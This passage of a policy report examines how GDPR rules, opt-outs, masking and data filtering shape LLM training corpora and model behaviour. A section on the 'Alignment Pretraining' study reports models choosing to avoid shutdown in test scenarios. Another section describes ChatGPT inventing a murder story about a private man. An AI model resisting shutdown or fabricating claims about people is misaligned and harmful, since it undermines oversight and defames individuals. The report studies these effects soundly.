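The team searched for personal data with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text with a fixed format. They replaced each email address, IP address and international bank account number they found with a marker. They did not search code or mathematics because the patterns flag too many harmless strings there. The three datasets that Longpre and colleagues audited also went through automatic filters for details that identify people, such as addresses.

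This kind of masking removes almost no text, because the sentence around the identifier stays, but it also leaves most of the personal data in place. If Anna's post had been in the corpus, her name, town, back operation and phone number would all have survived, although the EDPB says a format filter should catch phone numbers. The Apertus team set out to comply with European law, but its masking fell short of guidance published ten months later.

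Names have no fixed format, so removing them takes a second model that uses context to determine, for example, whether "Rose" is a person. Even at the 98–99% success rate that OpenAI reported to Canada's regulators for its masking tool, a corpus with a billion mentions of private individuals would still contain 10 to 20 million of them after masking. The tool also has to leave in the names of public figures, because otherwise the trained model could not answer questions such as who wrote a novel.

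#### Sensitive topics

The Apertus team scored documents in nine languages, including Polish, for toxicity and removed the most toxic 5% in each. The classifiers learned from examples of violence and of prejudice based on origin, sexuality, religion or disability. These traits overlap with the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, but the filter detects hostility, so it might delete a rant about a neighbour's religion and would almost certainly keep Tomasz's polite sentence about Piotr's multiple sclerosis.

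A filter for Article 9 would have to distinguish a person's diagnosis from a description of the disease. Excluding every health site would be simpler, but the results of Fan and colleagues suggest that a model would then learn less medicine. Dropping patients' forums and keeping the textbooks would lose less medical text and is the option closest to the EDPB's draft, but it would not remove a diagnosis mentioned on a cycling forum.

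#### Memorisation

Apertus also limits memorisation without deleting anything. Its training method, Goldfish loss, skips some tokens when it adjusts the model's parameters. The model reads those tokens but never learns to predict them, so it cannot easily recite a passage without gaps. About 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens were skipped. In a test, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some up to 128 times, and the method still prevented the model from reciting them word for word. It protects long passages better than short facts such as "Piotr has multiple sclerosis", which is only a few tokens long and which the model might learn from a paraphrase.

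### Individual opt-outs compared with site exclusion

No large developer publishes how many people have asked it to leave their data out, so the following calculation is an illustration and its figures for individuals are invented. Imagine a crawl of 15 trillion tokens, 60% of it English, and apply the loss rates that Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured for robots.txt:

15 trillion × (0.60 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.04) = 0.96 trillion tokens

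Now suppose that a million people opt out, that each of them appears in 10,000 tokens of text (roughly 7,500 English words), and that the developer finds exactly those passages:

1,000,000 × 10,000 = 10 billion tokens

| Measure | Tokens removed | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding sites that refuse AI crawlers | 960 billion | 6.4% |
| A million opt-outs, exact passages | 10 billion | 0.07% |
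| A million opt-outs, every document with a matching name | 1 trillion | 6.7% |

Excluding the sites removes 96 times as much text as deleting the exact passages. The last row assumes that the developer cannot tell apart people who share a name, and so deletes every document in which an objector's name appears. It counts 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens for each objector, which is too high for people with rare names and counts a document twice if it names two objectors. Even so, the estimate shows that the amount of text lost to opt-outs depends mostly on how precisely the developer can find people. A developer that can find the right passages would have difficulty arguing that honouring objections harms its model.

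Token counts measure how much data the developer loses, but they are a poor measure of the effect on privacy. The 10 billion tokens all concern people who asked to be left out, while most of the 960 billion probably don't concern anyone who minds being included.

### Swapping in synthetic text

The EDPB suggests replacing some or all real data with synthetic data where feasible. In principle, this keeps the corpus the same size. An invented forum thread about saddles, in which a cyclist has had an operation, could teach a model how people talk on forums but not who the mayor of Kraków is.

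Developers use synthetic text, but apparently not to replace personal data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data generated by three of the company's earlier models. OpenAI says this data serves purposes such as adding examples in fields and languages where real text is scarce, and does not mention using it to replace personal data.

### What developers disclose

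Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use a template that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Compliance was poor at first. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models.

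The EU could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) counted 39 summaries. By early December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, and 46 models still lacked one. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines helped.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Apertus gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. The grades are the judgement of a group that campaigns for disclosure, but the summaries support them. In August the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and that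 most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version.

In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model trained on more than ten trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl, and that GPTBot is designed to respect robots.txt. OpenAI also applies sites' refusals of GPTBot to ready-made datasets where it can. The crawled data goes back to about March 2013, before OpenAI existed, so some of it must have come from someone else's archive. OpenAI writes only that it uses "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal data. Its list of sources includes "community and general-interest sites", which may or may not cover a forum for cyclists in Kraków. Anna could not tell from the summary whether she has anything to object to.

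Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that its crawler respects robots.txt "where appropriate". In an earlier privacy notice, Anthropic made the same promise without that qualification. The new wording makes the promise harder to check, though it does not prove a change in practice.

California has required similar disclosures since January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had each addressed all or most of the required topics without identifying any datasets. The EU's template, however, has led OpenAI to name Common Crawl.

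### One model for the whole world

A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, because adding a separate European version would nearly double the cost. European rules could therefore change the training data of models used in every country. A developer could also exclude Europeans' data, or change nothing and rely on weak enforcement. There is some evidence for each of these three outcomes.

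Developers' use of robots.txt is the main evidence that European rules affect training data worldwide, but European law may not be the cause. The Apertus team applied its robots.txt filter to text in every language and from every country, and OpenAI describes a single corpus for GPT-6 Astra without distinguishing European sites from others. However, OpenAI announced that it would respect robots.txt in August 2023, before the AI Act became law, and American publishers were among those demanding that it do so. OpenAI's process for people without an account to object to training is clearer evidence of European influence, because OpenAI created it only after Italy's Garante intervened, but it affects far less text.

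Social networks, which know where their users live, have excluded posts by region. Meta kept Europeans' posts out of training for almost a year, and X permanently excluded about three months of them. A scraper has less information about where authors live. It could skip addresses ending in .pl, but it would still collect what Poles write on American sites. Skipping text in Polish would remove Anna's post, but also most of what the model could learn about Poland. Skipping Spanish or French would mostly remove text by people outside Europe. If the scraper kept English, it would also keep everything Europeans write in English.

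Excluding European data from training might not put a developer beyond the GDPR's reach, because a company with an office and customers in Europe would still have to argue about jurisdiction. Developers that scrape do not seem to be excluding it anyway. OpenAI, for example, reports substantial coverage of the EU's official languages in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

The remaining possibility is that little changes. The 46 missing summaries and the court ruling that annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI support this. But in August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and by December its tracker also listed Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. This shows that developers outside Europe do respond to a European duty, at least when it only requires a document.

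The evidence fits a mixed result, in which developers take the cheap and visible measures everywhere but may not take the others. Website owners can put a refusal in a robots.txt file and check their server logs to see whether GPTBot stays away. Outsiders cannot see whether a company masks names or deletes diagnoses, the measures that would help Anna and Piotr. Unless a regulator inspects the data, outsiders can only test the finished model.

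## What changes in the data do to a model's behaviour

No published study appears to have tested how a ruling on legal basis changes a model's behaviour. A direct test would compare two versions of one model, one trained on everything the developer wanted to collect and one on only what a regulator would allow. No large developer is known to have released such a pair. The closest substitute is Fan and colleagues' test, which left out sites that refuse AI crawlers, regardless of what personal data those sites held. The filter even slightly raised the share of personal blogs in the training text, while lowering the shares of news and of science and technology.

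The rest of the evidence comes from experiments that added or removed text for other reasons, usually safety. How far the results apply to a filter meant to protect Anna Kowalska and Piotr Nowak depends on what the researchers removed.

### Removing a whole subject

Deleting a subject from the training text can leave a model without the related ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set, and they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest. On a version of a biology test that hid the alternative answers, the model did no better than chance, while its scores on unrelated subjects held up. It also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material,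 more than ten times as many as models withstand when developers only suppress the knowledge after training.

Fan and colleagues removed a similar share of text and saw no change in general knowledge, so the amount of text a filter removes is a poor guide to its effect. A model loses an ability when the filter removes nearly all the text that teaches it, and when sites refuse crawlers, copies of their text and substitutes for it are usually still available elsewhere.

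Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to the health data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR by removing medical text. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared a filter that deleted whole medical documents with one that deleted only medical words and phrases. An unfiltered model could match the largest model's predictions of medical text with about 1/30 of the computing power after document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 after phrase filtering. The filtered models scored about as well as guesswork on two medical exams. The phrase filter slightly weakened their knowledge of biology but did not affect more distant subjects. The effect grew with model size, so it would probably persist in a commercial model.

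A chatbot company that removed health text this way would protect Piotr, but its chatbot could no longer answer medical questions. Article 9 does not require that, because it protects data about people's health, not general medical knowledge. Nobody appears to have tested the narrower filter that the law implies, which would delete identifiable people's diagnoses but keep medical textbooks. The phrase filter shows that a developer could delete Tomasz's sentence about Piotr's multiple sclerosis without losing the surrounding thread about bicycles. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that come from few documents. A private person's illness is that kind of fact, so filtering may work well on it, provided the filter finds it.

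Rathi and Radford also trained their models to decline medical questions. The model trained without whole medical documents declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with only the medical phrases removed declined medical questions twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered data, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. A developer that removes every page mentioning an illness could therefore find it harder to train its chatbot to decline medical questions without also declining ordinary ones.

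Filtering the training data does not help Piotr if the chatbot can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. As long as the forum thread is online, a chatbot that finds it can repeat his diagnosis.

### Removing unpleasant text

Toxic text affects a model differently from facts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each model twice.

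More 4chan data made the untreated models more toxic. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained on 10% 4chan data scored 50, and the clean model, trained without it, scored 41. The order reversed when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activations during text generation. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16 and predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The clean model needed strong steering to get down to 20, and its general performance suffered more. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, lowered the 4chan model's score to 27 but the clean model's only to 39. The benefit from steering began to shrink when 4chan made up more than about 10% of the training data.

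The researchers think a model trained on a lot of abusive text represents abuse more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without damaging much else. To reconcile this with their own result, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering reliably removes knowledge, but not tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Both results come from small models.

If the rule holds, developers who follow the EDPB's suggestion and drop abusive forums to protect people would lose some of the text that helps a model recognise abuse, along with the personal data. Masking the victims' names and keeping the insults might avoid that loss, since a model can learn what an insult is without learning who was insulted. Nobody seems to have tried this.

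*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five standard filters to 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. Large enough models with enough training did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered ones. A developer could cite this result at the necessity step of the three-step test to argue that it needs all the text it can get. But the result is no argument against masking Anna's phone number, because the filters removed about half the text or more and masking the number removes almost nothing.

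### What the text says about AI

Some of the text in a crawl is about AI itself, from science fiction to research on deceptive machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up behaviour from such text. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. When asked to act as an AI assistant, the model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI, about 9% of the main training set, lowered this rate to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding about 1% synthetic stories in which AI systems behave well lowered it to 9%.

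The difference remained after later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good stories. The model trained on the good stories scored two to four points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. However, the scenarios were multiple-choice questions, and the models were far weaker than commercial ones.

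Privacy filters do not target writing about AI, but they could remove some of it by accident, because news and technology sites publish a lot of it and refuse crawlers more often than other sites do. It is unclear how this would change a model's behaviour, since those sites publish both alarmed and enthusiastic writing about AI. A developer could also easily outweigh any such effect by adding text. In this experiment, adding 1% of chosen text had a larger effect than deleting 9%, and the GDPR does not stop a developer from writing its own stories about well-behaved machines.

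### Whose text a filter removes

Filters for sensitive content can also remove text about minorities. A 2021 study linked the word list used to filter the C4 dataset to a loss of terms for vulnerable groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl. They used Wikidata, a public database, to look up the people named in the samples, and compared how often each filter removed sentences about men and women of different origins. The table shows four of the filters.

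| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, web text | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The direction of the skew depends on the filter. Word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed text about women more often, but the quality filters removed more text about men and far more text in total. The study could count only people with a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't cover private individuals such as Anna.

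*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, examined sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. Among these, the Shutterstock list had flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figure for Central Americans was 99%, but the audit included regions with as few as 50 sentences, so a few websites may explain it. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. None of the filters screens for private information, so they let it through. When a separate safety model checked the sentences that had passed all four, about a third of its flags concerned privacy.

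A filter built for Article 9 would search for different words and might skew the data more. A woman who writes "my husband" reveals as much about her sexual orientation as a man who does, but software that searches for words like "gay" will mostly flag text about sexual minorities. The same applies to religious minorities in a country where one faith is the default. If developers delete whatever such software flags, they will train models on less text about the ordinary lives of the people Article 9 is meant to protect.

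Replacing names would do less damage than deleting text, because the post about a gay couple's cycling holiday would stay in. But tools that mask names can be biased too. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested off-the-shelf tools for demographic bias using more than 4,000 names. If a tool misses one group's names more often, that group gets less protection.

### Do Europe's languages suffer?

Meta's case for using Europeans' posts implies that a model trained without them would perform worse in European languages and on questions about European culture. No published experiment appears to compare the same model trained with and without those posts, so the evidence for the claim is indirect.

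Some of that evidence points against Meta. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed sites that refuse AI crawlers from the data for Apertus, the losses outside English were mainly in the European languages with the most text. Apertus still did well on multilingual tests, though nobody trained an unfiltered version for comparison. The small models that Fan and colleagues trained also performed adequately without text from news publishers. That result was for English, but the facts a Polish speaker would expect a chatbot to know, such as who wrote *Lalka* or how people celebrate name days, also appear on thousands of pages outside Facebook.

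The claim is stronger for how people write. Slang, dialect and jokes are more common in posts than on news sites. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open training datasets often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language, which suggests that a huge crawl can still miss how a community talks. The same could be true of Silesian, or of the way Polish teenagers write. Social media may also hold much of the online text in languages that have little of it. Even so, a benefit from some posts would not show that Meta needs all of them.

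### Masking, inventing and refusing

Removing names from training data is the measure most directly aimed at people like Piotr. But *KLUE* (2021), a Korean benchmark, noted that removing personal details from training text lowers a model's performance, and its developers masked only the 16 kinds that fixed patterns can catch. Removing names also protects people less than it appears to. *Behind the Mask* describes how the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, were traced to him through another dataset even though they did not carry his name.

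In the most radical experiment, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues replaced the names of people, places, organisations and events with placeholders before training models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters. The software that replaced the names missed an estimated 10–13% of them, but the models' ability to recall facts unaided still fell almost to chance. When given the relevant text, the models did better than ordinary ones. In one test that drew on Wikipedia, they answered 45% of questions correctly, compared with 36% for ordinary models, and declined to answer 19%, compared with 11%.

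That looks promising, because a model that relies on evidence has less reason to invent facts. But the system also masked names in every question and restored them in the answer, which an ordinary chatbot does not do. The researchers also masked Kraków and Napoleon, not just private individuals. A legal filter would leave both names in, so the model would still learn to answer questions about people from memory, and might do the same when asked about Piotr.

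A milder method leaves the names in the text but changes what the model learns to write. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) reports a test on a one-billion-parameter model and fictitious people. After ordinary training, 34% of the model's answers contained one of these people's names and 28% were fully correct. Two altered versions of the training cut the share containing a name to 4% and 1.5%, while the share of fully correct answers fell only to 21–22%. So a model can link facts to a name in the question without writing the name in its answer. A chatbot trained this way would probably not name Piotr if asked which Kraków cyclist has multiple sclerosis, but it might still answer if asked what illness Piotr Nowak has.

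#### Complaints about false statements

noyb has taken ChatGPT's errors about people to regulators. In April 2024 it complained in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it along with everything else about that person. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

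noyb relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It is hard to see how a change to the crawl would have helped Holmen. The murder was presumably not in the training data, and a chatbot that had read more about him might have described him correctly, at the price of knowing more about a private man. Removing every mention of him would not have stopped it from inventing a biography either. He needed a chatbot that admits it has no information, and developers mostly teach that after pretraining. This is one place where the GDPR's principles pull apart, since data minimisation favours a model that has read nothing about Holmen and accuracy is only served if that model also declines to guess.

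#### The man ChatGPT could not name

Blocking answers can also cause problems. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon fixed it. Users found that several other names had the same effect. Two belonged to people about whom ChatGPT had earlier made false accusations: Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Another was Guido Scorza, who sat on the board of Italy's Garante.

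These refusals came from a filter on the output, so they are not evidence about training data. They show that blocking a name to protect one person also blocks everyone who shares it, as happened with David Mayer. A block on "Piotr Nowak" would fail in the same way as a search of the dataset for his name, by catching other men called Piotr Nowak and missing text that uses his nickname.

### Later training and other data

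After training a model on the crawl, developers train it further, first on example conversations and then on judgements of which answers are better (preference training). This can change its behaviour a great deal. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey answers, varying the share that matched one group's views, for example Democrats' or Republicans'. When tested on the same questions, the models exaggerated any imbalance in the data. Further training on balanced example answers brought one model back to the middle from any starting point, but preference training left much of the slant in place. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that a model's safety-related values rose during training on example answers and fell during preference training.

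Pretraining still affects a model's behaviour after later training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 14 models before and after later training and concluded that their internal representation of moral concepts forms in pretraining and that later stages only rework it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models, which developers use to score answers in later training, and found that they carried over biases from the language models they were built on. Scraped text can therefore influence even the stage meant to correct its effects. One explanation, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) credits to Marks and colleagues, is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text and later training brings out one of them as the assistant.

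On this evidence, a privacy filter on the crawl would affect what a model can recall about people much more than its opinions and manners, which developers can adjust afterwards. Developers can also fill some of the gaps that a filter leaves. For example, they could license text from medical sites that refuse crawlers and, like Fan and colleagues in their medical test, add it late in training.

Synthetic text is an imperfect substitute for scraped data because a model can pass on its leanings through the text it generates. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the outputs of politically slanted ones, using tasks with no explicit opinion questions, and the smaller models picked up the slant. The experiment did not test whether facts about private people can be passed on in the same way. If they can, a developer that trains on the output of another company's model could inherit personal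 data that company scraped.

Users' conversations may matter more than any of these sources, since they show a developer what people want from a chatbot and often contain more about users' health and families than a forum post would. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that OpenAI has let users keep their chats out of training since April 2023, after Italy's order. If a friend of Piotr's asks ChatGPT how to help Piotr with his multiple sclerosis, the friend may never change that setting, and Piotr cannot change it on the friend's behalf.
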